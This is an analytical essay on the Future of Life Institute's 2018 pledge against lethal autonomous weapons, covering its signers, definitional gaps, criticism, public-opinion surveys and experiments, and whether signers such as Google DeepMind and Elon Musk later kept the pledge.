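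Another weakness of promises is that a firm that turns down a contract may lose it to a competitor that never signed, so the pledge could not replace the law its signers were calling for. Conn (2018) described a similar problem for states in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, FLI's list of answers to common questions, arguing that an international agreement is vital because it lets countries give up the weapons without falling behind their adversaries.

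FLI did not distinguish very clearly between pledges and open letters. It filed the pledge under "Open Letters" on its website and invites visitors to add their names in a form "to express your support". That wording suits a petition, and a hurried visitor could sign without noticing that they had made a promise. At the launch, however, FLI stressed the promise. Tegmark said he was excited to see AI leaders "shifting from talk to action". The Verge reported, in an article carried by MacSurfer (2018), that the people involved had never before pledged individually not to develop autonomous weapons.

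### The launch in Stockholm

Tegmark announced the pledge at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, an annual meeting that draws more than 5,000 researchers and where Russell and Walsh had presented the 2015 letter. According to FLI's press release, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018), the signers already included over 160 companies and organisations from 36 countries and 2,400 individuals from 90 countries.

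The release first listed six organisations: Google DeepMind, University College London, the XPRIZE Foundation, the robot maker Clearpath Robotics, and the European and Swedish AI societies. It then listed seven people: Hassabis, Sobel, Elon Musk, and the AI professors Russell, Yoshua Bengio, Anca Dragan and Walsh. The two AI societies also helped organise that year's conference, so the pledge had the backing of the conference's hosts.

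FLI must have collected most of these names before the launch. Its page for the pledge is dated 6 June 2018, six weeks earlier, which may be when it opened the text for signature. However, the dates on its website are unreliable, as its page for the July 2015 letter is dated February 2016.

More signers joined over the summer. The pledge had more than 170 organisations on the day of the launch, according to WHYY's *AI innovators take pledge against autonomous killer weapons*, a report from the American broadcaster NPR. On 4 August, Kumar (2018) reported over 220 organisations and 2,800 individuals in *FLI July, 2018 Newsletter*. By 27 August the list had nearly 300 organisations, according to DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018), published on a US Defense Department information service.

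After that the growth slowed. The pledge's page showed 5,218 signatures in April 2026 and the same number in August. Close to half of those date from the launch or earlier. The total is less than a sixth of the 34,378 shown for the 2015 letter. Signing a promise is a bigger commitment than signing an appeal, which may explain part of the gap, but the letter also had three more years to collect names.

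### How a list of names persuades

The published list of signers of a letter or pledge can persuade people in several ways, which do not all work under the same conditions.

The most obvious reason to trust the signers is their expertise. Readers who cannot judge the technology themselves may trust people who can, provided the signers know about the particular point at issue. The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* has impressive expert signers, including Bengio, the computer scientist Donald Knuth, and Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. They are well qualified to say whether a small drone could recognise a face, but they have no special knowledge of whether such drones would make war more likely, which is the claim made in the practical clause. The press release called the organisations that signed "AI-related", but the list came to include a solar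 energy company, a firm of architects and the Sisters of St. Francis, which could not be expected to know about either question.

Prestige works differently, because a famous name attracts attention whether or not its owner is an expert. FLI's release mentioned Musk after Hassabis and Sobel, but many headlines put Musk first or named nobody else. *Top AI Researchers—Including Elon Musk—Pledge to Never, Ever Help Anyone* (Meyer, 2018) reported that Musk sat on FLI's board. In the same summer, FLI awarded $2 million in research grants with money he had donated. Because of these ties, his signature was more useful as publicity than as an independent endorsement. Prestige can also fade if the public comes to dislike the person.

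A large number of signers suggests that a view is normal in a field, but as with the 2015 letter, there is no figure for how many people declined to sign. The 2,400 individuals who had signed by the launch equalled nearly half the conference's usual attendance, but they came from everywhere, and nobody counted how many were in Stockholm. The list of organisations also contains errors. Two companies appear twice, and some entries read only "Journal" or "founder". These errors hardly change the total, but they suggest that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) checked the entries lightly. On its list for the 2015 letter, FLI calls a signature "verified" only if it has been in direct contact with the signer or the signer has publicly declared support. It puts the rest through checks such as email verification.

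A public list can also affect the people on it. An engineer who objects to weapons work may stay quiet for fear of being the only one. From the list, the engineer can learn that colleagues agree and that everyone else can see this too, which economists and philosophers call common knowledge. This makes refusal safer, because a manager can replace one reluctant engineer more easily than fifty. But it only works if the signers give their employers and their colleagues look at the list. Dozens of signers named Google or DeepMind as their employer, including Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, so the pledge could plausibly have changed what people inside that company expected of one another.

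Finally, a list is a record that journalists, employees or rivals can use years later to check whether someone kept the promise. To do so, they need evidence of the signer's later conduct, which means they must be able to identify the signer, and many entries give only a name and the words "Software Engineer". They also need to know what the signer promised, which is harder to determine than it seems.

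### Four hard cases

The pledge describes lethal autonomous weapons only in passing and does not define them. The signers could not rely on an agreed definition either, because none exists, according to UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. FLI gave one definition in its press release and another in its answers to common questions, and these differ from each other and from the pledge's description. In those answers, FLI also wrote that readers should not attribute its more detailed views to the signers, who had agreed only to the text of the pledge.

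| Text | What counts as the weapon | What FLI excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | One that selects and engages targets without human intervention | Nothing |
| Press release | One that identifies, targets and kills a person when no human makes the final decision | Drones under human control; systems that only defend against other weapons |
| Answers to common questions | One that ultimately decides whether to attack a particular person | Semi-autonomous and remotely piloted systems; defences against other weapons; nonlethal weapons; cyberweapons |

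A drone that picks out a tank and destroys it, killing the crew, fits the wording of the pledge. It is doubtful that the drone fits the third version, because it targeted a vehicle and not a particular person. The word "support" also causes problems, as does the question of whom a signature binds.

Suppose a researcher signs the pledge and publishes a vision system that recognises people from the air, and an arms company then builds it into an autonomous weapon. Whether the researcher has broken the pledge depends on what "support" means. If it covers any work that contributes to a weapon, the researcher has broken the pledge. But then no signer could safely publish in computer vision, and it is hard to believe that so many academics meant to promise that. If support requires knowing about the weapon and intending to help, the researcher has kept the pledge, but would break it by knowingly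 helping the company with the code.

One signer, the AI company Lucid, closed this gap for itself by stating that it "will not allow use of any AI technology it creates for weaponry" (Conn 2018, *About the LAWS Pledge*). This goes well beyond the pledge because it covers every kind of weapon and customers' use of the technology. To keep such a promise, a company would need licence terms that forbid military use and a way to find out who breaks them.

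The main difficulty for a company that sells cloud services to a defence ministry is finding out how the ministry uses them. The ministry might use the servers for payroll or to train targeting software, and the company may have no right to see which. The company isn't trading in weapons, but whether it supports their development depends on what the ministry runs. Defense One's *Google DeepMind Researchers Join Pledge Not to Work in Lethal AI* (2018) reported that Google's cloud division was then seeking a huge Pentagon contract called JEDI. It also pointed out that the pledge would not stop DeepMind from working for the military, or from adapting a system like its Go-playing program AlphaGo to classify images. A signer who sold cloud services could be sure of keeping the pledge only by inspecting the customer's work, which a ministry is unlikely to allow for secret projects.

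DeepMind signed the pledge, but Google, which had owned the lab since 2014, is not on the list of organisations. DeepMind could therefore keep its own staff away from autonomous weapons while its research passed to a parent that had made no such promise to FLI. Google did say in June 2018 that it would not help develop AI for weapons whose principal purpose is to injure people, according to the Arms Control Association's *Few Tech Firms Limit Autonomous Weapons*. However, Google could change that policy without consulting anyone who had signed the pledge.

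Musk signed as an individual, but the list of organisations does not include Tesla, SpaceX or OpenAI, which he had co-founded. A chief executive who approves a weapons contract takes part in the work, so a personal promise can restrain a whole company for as long as that person runs it. Dean's signature is harder to interpret, because he led a research division but did not decide which contracts Google accepted. Organisations such as the European AI society raise a similar doubt, because a society can promise as a body not to support weapons but can't make that promise on behalf of its members.

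The last case is a weapon with a nominal human supervisor. A gun turret finds a person and takes aim, and an operator, who has a few seconds to approve the shot, always does. The Verge gave nearly the same example, describing a human who is "simply rubber-stamping" the machine's decisions. The turret is acceptable under the definition in FLI's press release, because a person makes the final decision, but probably not under the moral clause, because the operator has in effect handed that decision to the machine.

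The pledge leaves out "meaningful human control", a phrase from the 2015 letter that at least prompts the question of how much the operator contributes. A few months before the pledge, dozens of AI and robotics experts boycotted the South Korean university KAIST over reported work with a defence firm, and KAIST promised to do no research on "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". Nobody had settled what "meaningful" requires, but a critic could still hold KAIST to the word in a case like the turret, while a signer of the pledge could claim that any human approval was enough.

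In each of these cases the signers judge their own conduct. The pledge names nobody to hear complaints and has no procedure for removing a signer who breaks it. A company with a contract that may break the pledge can adopt the narrow reading and stay on the list.

### Criticism and the organisers' answers

Scharre, the analyst who had argued with Russell over the film, told The Verge that the pledge was unlikely to affect international policy. He said most governments already agreed with its main promise, and at least 30 countries had supervised autonomous weapons to defend against rockets and missiles. "The real debate is in the middle space," he said, and he found FLI's press release somewhat ambiguous about it, a criticism supported by the case of a human who supervises a weapon in name only.

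He also saw a lack of "sustained engagement from AI researchers" in explaining their concerns to policymakers. This was a little harsh on Russell, who had addressed the CCW in person in 2015 and 2017, but it was a fair description of most people who sign online pledges. Two weeks after the launch, the Future of Life Institute gave Scharre the first slot in its podcast *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate* (2018), which also featured Walsh and several campaigners. They discussed why it is so hard to define these weapons and draw a line.

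Other critics focused on who had not signed. The Outline's *AI developers promise they won't automate murder, with one notable exception* noted that the list lacked Northrop Grumman, Boeing, General Atomics and Textron, which together held 66 per cent of the American military drone market. Microsoft and Amazon had not signed either. Futurism called the US Defense Department perhaps the most notable absentee, since it had just set up a centre to speed up its use of AI.

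These absences matter more for a pledge than for a letter from AI researchers, which can carry weight without Boeing's name on it. A promise not to build weapons means little if the main weapons makers don't make it. In FLI's defence, the arms companies lacked some of the expertise they would need. The Outline conceded that Northrop Grumman and Boeing "aren't exactly AI software giants". If they had to recruit from the same pool of researchers as other companies, a pledge among those researchers could slow them down. But a large share of qualified people would have to sign and then refuse to work on the weapons, and nobody had shown that either condition held.

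Futurism's reporter also complained that the signers had ignored cyberweapons, and The Outline criticized the pledge for not covering uses such as police facial recognition. FLI had left cyberweapons out deliberately. It never meant the pledge as a general rejection of military AI, and said it regarded a role for AI in the military as "inevitable and potentially positive". The pledge's narrow aim made it easier for people who disagreed about the military to sign the same text.

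FLI responded to the objection that countries such as the United States already had policies requiring humans to make the decision to kill. It said that the policies were ambiguous about what "target" and "autonomous" mean, and that governments could change them at any time. Both criticisms also apply to the pledge, whose signers could withdraw just as easily. Tallinn appealed to the major powers' self-interest, telling Gizmodo that by developing such weapons they "might end up handing over their power to non-state actors" (*Thousands of Top AI Experts Vow to Never Build Lethal Autonomous Weapons*).

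FLI had no comparable answer on enforcement. The Outline's reporter wrote that FLI had no real bargaining power, that a company that broke the pledge "would just look bad", and that an expensive Pentagon contract could tempt companies to break it. The campaign was more or less counting on that penalty, since the signers wrote of "stigmatizing" an arms race. A firm that competes for scarce AI researchers has much more reason to fear looking bad than one whose main customer is the Defense Department.

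Two protests from earlier in 2018 support this view. KAIST made its promise after researchers threatened to stop working with it. According to *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018), about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and the company decided not to renew the contract. In both cases the protesters named one institution and one project, and could withhold something the institution needed. FLI's pledge had far more signers but did not target a particular institution or project.

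In October 2022 a group of robot makers made a more exact pledge. They promised not to weaponise their general-purpose robots, and wrote that they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that governments use for defence and law enforcement. Fortune (2022) reported that Stop Killer Robots quickly drew attention to how little this seemed to cover, and that Tesla, which had just shown a prototype humanoid robot, did not sign. The more exact wording clarified what the companies were promising, but also exposed how much they were leaving out.

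## What surveys and experiments show about public opinion

Surveys found more opposition to autonomous weapons than support for them years before *Slaughterbots* appeared. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter used a YouGov survey to ask 1,000 Americans about machines making lethal targeting decisions, and 55 per cent objected, she reported in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*. Two years later, University of British Columbia researchers surveyed more than 1,000 people in 54 countries and found a majority against the weapons, according to Robohub's *Global majority want autonomous weapons banned* (2015). Their sample did not represent any country's population.

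Campaigners wanted such figures partly because the Martens clause of the Hague Convention encourages states to consider the "dictates of the public conscience" when no specific rule covers a practice. Human Rights Watch had argued that autonomous weapons would fail this test, and Carpenter ran her survey to find out whether the public felt the revulsion the group described. Many of the people the film reached already opposed these weapons, which limits how much of the opposition can be credited to it.

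### The Ipsos surveys before and after the film

The polling company Ipsos asked the same question in three international surveys, which are the best available record of change in public opinion. The first dates from January 2017, ten months before the film. Ipsos' *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons* names no outside client for it. Human Rights Watch commissioned the second for the Stop Killer Robots coalition. Interviews ran from 26 November to 7 December 2018, a year after the film and four months after the pledge, according to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of* (2019). The coalition commissioned the third, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021).

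Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) gives the wording of the survey question. Ipsos told respondents that the UN was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of weapons that, unlike current drones, could select and attack targets without human intervention. It then asked how they felt about the use of such weapons in war. The question was fairly neutral and didn't mention killer robots or dead civilians, though the word "moral" may have nudged some people towards a moral objection.

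| Interviews | Countries | Adults | Opposed | In favour | Unsure | In favour in India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 24 | 11,500 | 56% | 24% | 19% | 60% |
| November–December 2018 | 26 | 18,795 | 61% | 22% | 17% | 50% |
| November 2020–January 2021 | 28 | 20,505 | 61% | 21% | 17% | 56% |

The coalition's own *Opposition to killer robots remains strong* reports that 62 per cent were opposed in the last survey. The difference is probably due to rounding.

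Opposition rose by five points over the period when FLI released the film and the pledge. Changes in the list of countries do not explain the rise. Israel, the Netherlands and Colombia joined in 2018, but the average for that year is 61 per cent with or without them. Saudi Arabia dropped out, but as one of 24 countries it could hardly have lowered the 2017 average by more than a point or two.

Changes within individual countries are harder to connect with the film. Support fell from 47 to 32 per cent in China and from 34 to 24 per cent in the United States, which had been the most supportive countries after India. But opposition also fell in the countries where it had been highest, from 69 to 59 per cent in Russia and by a point or two in Peru, Spain and Argentina. Some of this is probably regression to the mean, because an extreme survey result is often partly due to chance and tends to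 be followed by a more ordinary one. China's change is too large for chance alone, but it is hard to see why a film in English would turn Chinese respondents against the weapons while Russians became less opposed.

The film's viewers alone cannot account for the five-point rise in opposition. If they were typical of the public, 56 per cent already opposed the weapons, and the film could win over only the other 44 per cent. It would have had to reach about 11 per cent of adults (5 ÷ 0.44) and convert every viewer who was not yet opposed. In a group of countries that includes China and India, that means hundreds of millions of people, whereas FLI claimed 70 million views three years later. News coverage also reached people who never watched the film and may have influenced some of them. But the Google employees' protest over Project Maven and the boycott of KAIST also took place in 2018. Ipsos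 measured the combined effect of all these events and had no comparison group of people whom the campaign had not reached.

Opposition stopped rising after 2018, and a change in the third survey may even hide a slight fall. Ipsos raised the upper age limit from 64 to 74. Opposition increases with age, from 54 per cent among people under 35 to 69 per cent among those aged 50 to 74, so the added respondents probably raised the average a little.

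Ipsos ran another large survey in September and October 2024, this time for Lex International, with 20,025 adults in 27 countries. It covered the development of autonomous weapons as well as their use. Ipsos' *New 27-country poll explores opinions for development, use of autonomous weapons systems* (2024) describes the method but gives no percentages, so it does not show whether the earlier trend continued.

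### Who objects, and why

India is the exception, with at least half of its respondents in favour of autonomous weapons in every survey. Ipsos warns that its Indian sample is more urban, educated and affluent than the general population, so the figure describes that group. The same caution applies to Russia, China and Turkey. Israelis split evenly in 2018, at 41 per cent each way.

Public opinion is a poor guide to what governments do. Turkish respondents were among the most opposed in both later surveys, with 78 and then 73 per cent opposed, although a Turkish company makes the Kargu-2 drone. In Russia, whose diplomats have done much to delay a treaty, 59 per cent were opposed in 2018. A YouGov poll for the coalition in October 2019 shows the gap more clearly because it asked about policy. Almost three in four respondents across ten European countries wanted their government to work towards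 an international ban, yet none of those governments was then working for new law, according to Human Rights Watch's *Europe poll supports killer robots ban* (2019).

In the two later surveys, Ipsos also asked opponents for their reasons. Each time, 66 per cent said that the weapons cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. Just over half said that the weapons would be unaccountable, and more than 40 per cent worried about technical failures. These are the coalition's traditional arguments. The other reasons listed in 2018 were that the weapons would be illegal or too expensive. The list did not include an arms race, terrorism or cheap mass killing, the dangers that Russell made the film to explain, though 9 per cent ticked "something else". The surveys are therefore little help in judging whether the film's own argument caught on.

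### Polls from 2025 and 2026

Recent polls for other clients suggest that opposition persists, but that it depends heavily on what people have in mind when they answer. Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults in spring 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit. According to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 48 per cent opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 per cent supported it. When respondents were asked to suppose that another country was building them, support rose to 53 per cent, and strong support roughly doubled to 25 per cent. "AI-enabled" includes many weapons that a human still aims, so the 48 per cent figure may understate opposition to autonomous weapons.

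Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), conducted for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, asked 1,976 American adults more specific questions in February 2026. Seventy-nine per cent wanted a human to make the final decision before any use of lethal force, including 81 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans. Only 21 per cent favoured developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons. Another 49 per cent would research them without deploying them, and 13 per cent opposed even research. Yet 71 per cent agreed that the United States should research and develop such weapons to understand them and defend against enemies who might use them. This position is far from that of the pledge, whose signers renounced development as well as use.

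Less than two weeks later, Morning Consult asked 2,200 Americans whether the military should adopt safeguards against using AI for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *ARI MC AI Military Use Survey topline* (2026) shows that 43 per cent answered "definitely" and 23 per cent "probably". Because the question combines two issues, someone who cares only about surveillance would also say yes. Both polls took place during a public dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over such limits, but 56 per cent of the February respondents had heard little or nothing about it, so many were probably giving a first reaction.

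The most detailed recent study casts doubt on the idea that the public is hostile to autonomous weapons. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) uses a January 2026 Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany, Taiwan and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". The mildest was analysing satellite images to find supply routes. The most extreme was a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. It received the lowest average rating in every country, but that average was below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain, where it was 3.89.

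This is surprising because Ipsos found in 2018 that between 52 and 72 per cent of people in seven of the same countries opposed autonomous weapons. Opinion may have softened since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but the questions also differ a great deal. A "defence system" that destroys "enemy units" sounds more acceptable than a lethal weapon that picks its own targets, and Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would have met more principled opposition. Separating the two explanations would require asking the 2018 question again.

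The researchers also looked at which beliefs go with support. For the autonomous system, a belief that AI benefits society counted about four times as much as a principled objection to machines making life-and-death decisions. People who thought AI was dangerous were slightly *more* willing to accept the system, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They offer two possible explanations. These people may see AI as powerful, expect other states to arm themselves with it, and conclude that their own side needs it too, or they may simply think AI is important, for good and ill. A single survey can't settle which is right. If the first is, a film about how deadly these weapons are could persuade some viewers that their country should have them, the same risk Russell ran when he appealed to governments' self-interest.

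### Rivals, troops and accidents

Unlike polls, experiments can show whether a text changes people's answers. Researchers randomly give respondents different versions of a text, so any difference in the answers must come from the text or from chance. They usually measure opinions that people state in a survey minutes later, with nothing at stake.

Michael Horowitz, then at the University of Pennsylvania, used this method to test whether the opposition Carpenter had found was firm. Some of his American respondents answered a plain question about autonomous weapons. Others first read that the weapons would protect US troops, or that they were, or were not, more effective than other weapons. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), Horowitz reports that support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary, and concludes that opposition is "contextual".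 According to a student reporter's account of one of his lectures, *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* in the Colgate Maroon-News, he said that moral qualms go away once adversaries are developing and deploying the weapons. Gallup's 14-point jump in support is consistent with this.

In *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Carpenter argued that Horowitz had led his respondents by presenting hypothetical advantages as facts, with no matching version in which the weapons malfunctioned or killed civilians. She also argued that a conscience restrains people when self-interest pulls the other way, so evidence that self-interest sways some of them does not show that the conscience is missing. She thought the useful part was the plain version of his question, in which 48 per cent opposed the weapons, 38 per cent supported them and 15 per cent were unsure.

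Horowitz answered that he had set out to measure how easily opinion changes and had never claimed to measure the public conscience. Most people know little about the subject and may make up an answer on the spot. He had left out a version in which the weapons performed worse, because Carpenter had already established that people start out opposed, and he expected bad news to increase that opposition. He also saw a problem with plain questions, because a pacifist who rejects all weapons will count as an opponent of autonomy.

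Carpenter is right that an experiment with mostly favourable messages cannot show where opinion would settle after a fair debate. Horowitz is right that a real debate will include those messages, because governments will supply them. His result is encouraging for the campaign, because if a sentence about protecting troops can raise support, a frightening film can plausibly lower it. Carpenter pointed to a similar experiment in which people's willingness to use nuclear weapons depended greatly on how many civilians would suffer. But the result is also worrying, because another message can reverse an opinion that changes so easily. The American figures show no sign of a lasting shift, since Gallup's 2025 result was within a point of Horowitz's on both support and opposition. The two surveys used different samples and wording, so the close match is partly luck.

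Later experiments examined the risk of accidents and included people outside the United States. *Autonomous weapons and ethical judgments* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2022) studied American attitudes experimentally. *Mind over Metal*, which the same three researchers later wrote with Anja Dahlmann, compared the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. It varied what respondents read about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Earlier studies had often used terrorists, which might have inflated support. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that information about risk affected people similarly in all four countries, while the type of enemy made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall.

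These results bear on Russell's view that it was a mistake to campaign on accidental targeting. Jungherr and colleagues describe earlier research that found some opponents have a fixed moral conviction, while others' views depend on how well the weapons work. The size of each group matters a good deal for the campaign's future, but the evidence is patchy. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, describe research on support, trust and blame as "quite thin", with data that "often point in many directions".

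### Films, labels and lists of names

Kevin Young and Carpenter came closest to testing a film like *Slaughterbots* in a study published in 2018. Critics had accused campaigners of scaring the public with science fiction, and Young and Carpenter wanted to know whether that worked. They explain in Good Authority, a political science site, that they showed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series, several featuring killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half of the respondents got this question before one about autonomous weapons, and half got it afterwards. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed the answers.

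Neither the label nor the reminder of science fiction had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had watched a lot of science fiction were more opposed, especially if they had just been asked about it. Young and Carpenter concluded that widespread opposition comes from fears about the weapons themselves rather than from the campaigners' language. The link with viewing habits is weaker evidence than the other findings because people choose what they watch, and whatever draws them to science fiction may also make them wary of autonomous weapons.

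If the result holds, Terminator imagery neither helped nor hurt the campaign much with the general public, and replacing it in press pictures would not have changed how many people object. But Russell mainly wanted to correct officials' idea of the danger, and their idea can change without anyone becoming more opposed. Reminding people of films they have seen is also a much weaker treatment than showing them an eight-minute film in which drones hunt students.

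None of these experimenters showed participants *Slaughterbots* or a list of expert signers. Both would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could randomly assign people to watch the film, a neutral film of the same length or no film, and then ask about arms races and proliferation as well as support. For the pledge, they could give everyone the same text with no signatures, those of thousands of researchers, or Elon Musk's alone. This would separate the effect of the argument from that of expertise, numbers and fame. Some groups should also read a counterargument about protecting troops or about a rival's programme, and everyone should answer again a month later to measure how much of any effect lasts.

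### Whether the signers spoke for their profession

The signatory lists do not show how many AI researchers disagreed. Surveying researchers whether or not they have joined a campaign partly solves this problem. In a 2019 survey published in 2021, Baobao Zhang and colleagues received responses from 524 researchers who had presented work at two leading machine-learning conferences. A large majority opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons. Respondents were much less opposed to other military work, especially on logistics.

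This survey is better evidence than either signatory list that the signers' view was common in their field. The researchers' greater tolerance of other military work also supports FLI's decision to keep the pledge narrow. However, most of the researchers Zhang's team invited did not reply, and those with strong feelings about ethics may have been more likely to respond. The survey also sampled conference authors, while engineers at arms companies, whose refusal would matter most, publish less. A researcher's opinion of colleagues who build weapons is also only indirect evidence of which contracts that researcher, or an employer, would turn down.

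## What signers and AI companies did afterwards

Showing that a signer broke the 2018 pledge requires evidence that the signer took part in or knowingly supported a project, and that the project was a weapon that selects and attacks people without human intervention. For the best-known signers, the public evidence up to late 2026 is fairly strong on their involvement but does not establish that the projects were such weapons. Compliance is even harder to prove because it consists mostly of turning down contracts, which companies seldom announce.

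### Google DeepMind and Demis Hassabis

DeepMind had made a much broader promise before it signed the pledge. Hassabis later said the terms of Google's 2014 purchase of the lab ruled out using its technology "for military or intelligence purposes". The quotation comes from *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* by Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind until June 2026 and the pledge's most severe critic from inside a company that signed it. In June 2018 Google also published AI principles that excluded weapons meant to injure people, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". By that summer three commitments covered DeepMind's work, and the pledge was the narrowest.

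Google dropped its own commitment first. On 4 February 2025, Hassabis co-wrote a post announcing new principles without the bans on weapons and surveillance. He cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change. In a later interview, he said "nothing's changed about our principles". He may have meant that Google's underlying values were the same, but the explicit bans were gone, as Turner pointed out to colleagues at the time.

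The pledge's signers promised nothing about their employers' policies, so rewriting a company policy does not break it. But the change removed an obstacle to military work. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's company xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage", for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting" and automated decision-making. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gave all its personnel access to Google's Gemini chatbot. In March 2026 Google added Gemini agents for the department's three million staff, still only for unclassified work.

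In late April 2026 Google agreed to let the military use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Under the contract, Google's technology "is not intended for", and "should not be used for", autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. Legal experts told Nolan (*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026) that this wording places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. According to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, Google has no right to veto the government's operational decisions and promised to adjust its safety filters on request, whereas OpenAI kept control of its own. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, reads the contract as obliging Google to remove any safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful.

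Turner argues that the 2025 change and the 2026 contract together "appear to violate that pledge". His case is strong on DeepMind's involvement, because DeepMind builds Gemini and cannot say that a separate part of Google made the product. Its leaders must also have known that the Pentagon wanted to keep the option of using autonomous weapons, because the Pentagon had broken with Anthropic two months earlier, partly over a limit on them.

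His case is weaker on whether Gemini is being used as an autonomous weapon, because there is no public evidence that anyone has used it to select and attack targets without human intervention. A DeepMind researcher who opposed the deal told Nolan that current models are too slow and too large to run on something like a drone, but feared that such contracts would set a precedent for later, more capable systems. On present evidence, the pledge does not clearly cover what DeepMind and Hassabis have done. Their conduct is still worse than that of an ordinary cloud company that cannot see what its customer is running, because Google accepted terms that would prevent it from stopping a forbidden use even if it found one. The 2014 promise, however, clearly no longer holds, because the military now uses DeepMind's technology every day.

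Google did withdraw from one project much closer to the pledge's subject. In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a $100 million prize contest for technology to control autonomous drone swarms by voice. Google's proposal was among those selected, but on 11 February the company told the government it was withdrawing, following an internal ethics review, according to records described in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). This is the best evidence of restraint at Google after it removed the weapons ban, though a company determined to avoid such weapons would not have applied. About eleven weeks after withdrawing, Google signed the classified contract.

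### Elon Musk and the drone-swarm contest

Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (16 February 2026) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that Musk's SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI were competing in the same contest. SpaceX was already a large defence contractor, but for rockets and satellites. According to The Decoder, the contest lasts six months and has five phases. Entrants first write software that turns spoken commands into instructions for drones in the air and at sea, then test it in the real world. Later phases include acquiring targets and, finally, engaging them. At the announcement, a defence official said the way people and machines interact would directly affect how lethal the systems were.

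Futurism's *Getting Swarmer* quoted the pledge that Musk signed in 2018 and concluded that he had put government money ahead of consistency. He has probably broken the spirit of the pledge. As with the Ukrainian swarms, whether he has broken its wording depends on whether the operator or the drones choose whom to attack. If the drones do, anyone who helped build the software has taken part in developing an autonomous weapon. The published description of the contest fits both possibilities.

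Of the signers considered here, Musk is the closest to a documented breach. He runs SpaceX, the product is meant for combat, and the final phases concern attacks. The evidence doesn't show how the software divides the choice of target between operator and machine, or whether SpaceX reached the phases in which that would matter.

Musk has since moved closer to weapons policy. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth named him a leader of Project Meridian, a Pentagon study of future warfare, together with Palmer Luckey, the founder of the arms company Anduril, and the former politician Newt Gingrich. Hegseth said the work would focus on "discovering, developing and fielding" weapons and systems for the coming decades (Demarest, 2026, *Musk returns to Trump world for Pentagon war study*). The leaders have 120 days to report, which makes their findings due in late January 2027. Advising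 on future weapons in general does not break the pledge, but recommending autonomous ones would be hard to distinguish from the support that signers promised not to give.

### Clearpath Robotics

Clearpath Robotics is a more hopeful case, though the evidence is limited. Its promise had more practical meaning than a philosopher's because the company makes autonomous machines. Conn reported in FLI's press release that when Clearpath signed, its co-founder Ryan Gariepy called the spread of lethal autonomous weapons "a clear and present danger to the citizens of every country". He hoped that governments would spend money on machines that make people healthier and safer.

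To confirm that Clearpath complied, an outsider would need to know who bought its robots after 2018 and what the buyers attached to them, and the pledge gave nobody a right to that information. Even if Clearpath did comply, that would be weak evidence that the pledge influenced it. By FLI's own account, Gariepy had long strongly opposed these weapons, so Clearpath would very likely have refused the work anyway.

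### KAIST and Project Maven

Two protests in the months before the pledge did change how an institution acted. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) briefly describes both. In it, Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, sought to explain why AI researchers had won several disputes with their employers and governments. The table compares the two 2018 protests with a third, which Google employees organised in 2026.

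| | KAIST boycott | Project Maven letter | Classified-work letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | April 2018 | April 2018 | April 2026 |
| Signers | 50 researchers | 3,000 Google employees, later about 4,000 | Over 600 Google employees, later about 1,000 |
| Demand | No autonomous weapons work with an arms company | Leave one Pentagon project | Refuse all classified work |
| Response | KAIST soon agreed | Google agreed in June 2018 | Google signed the contract |

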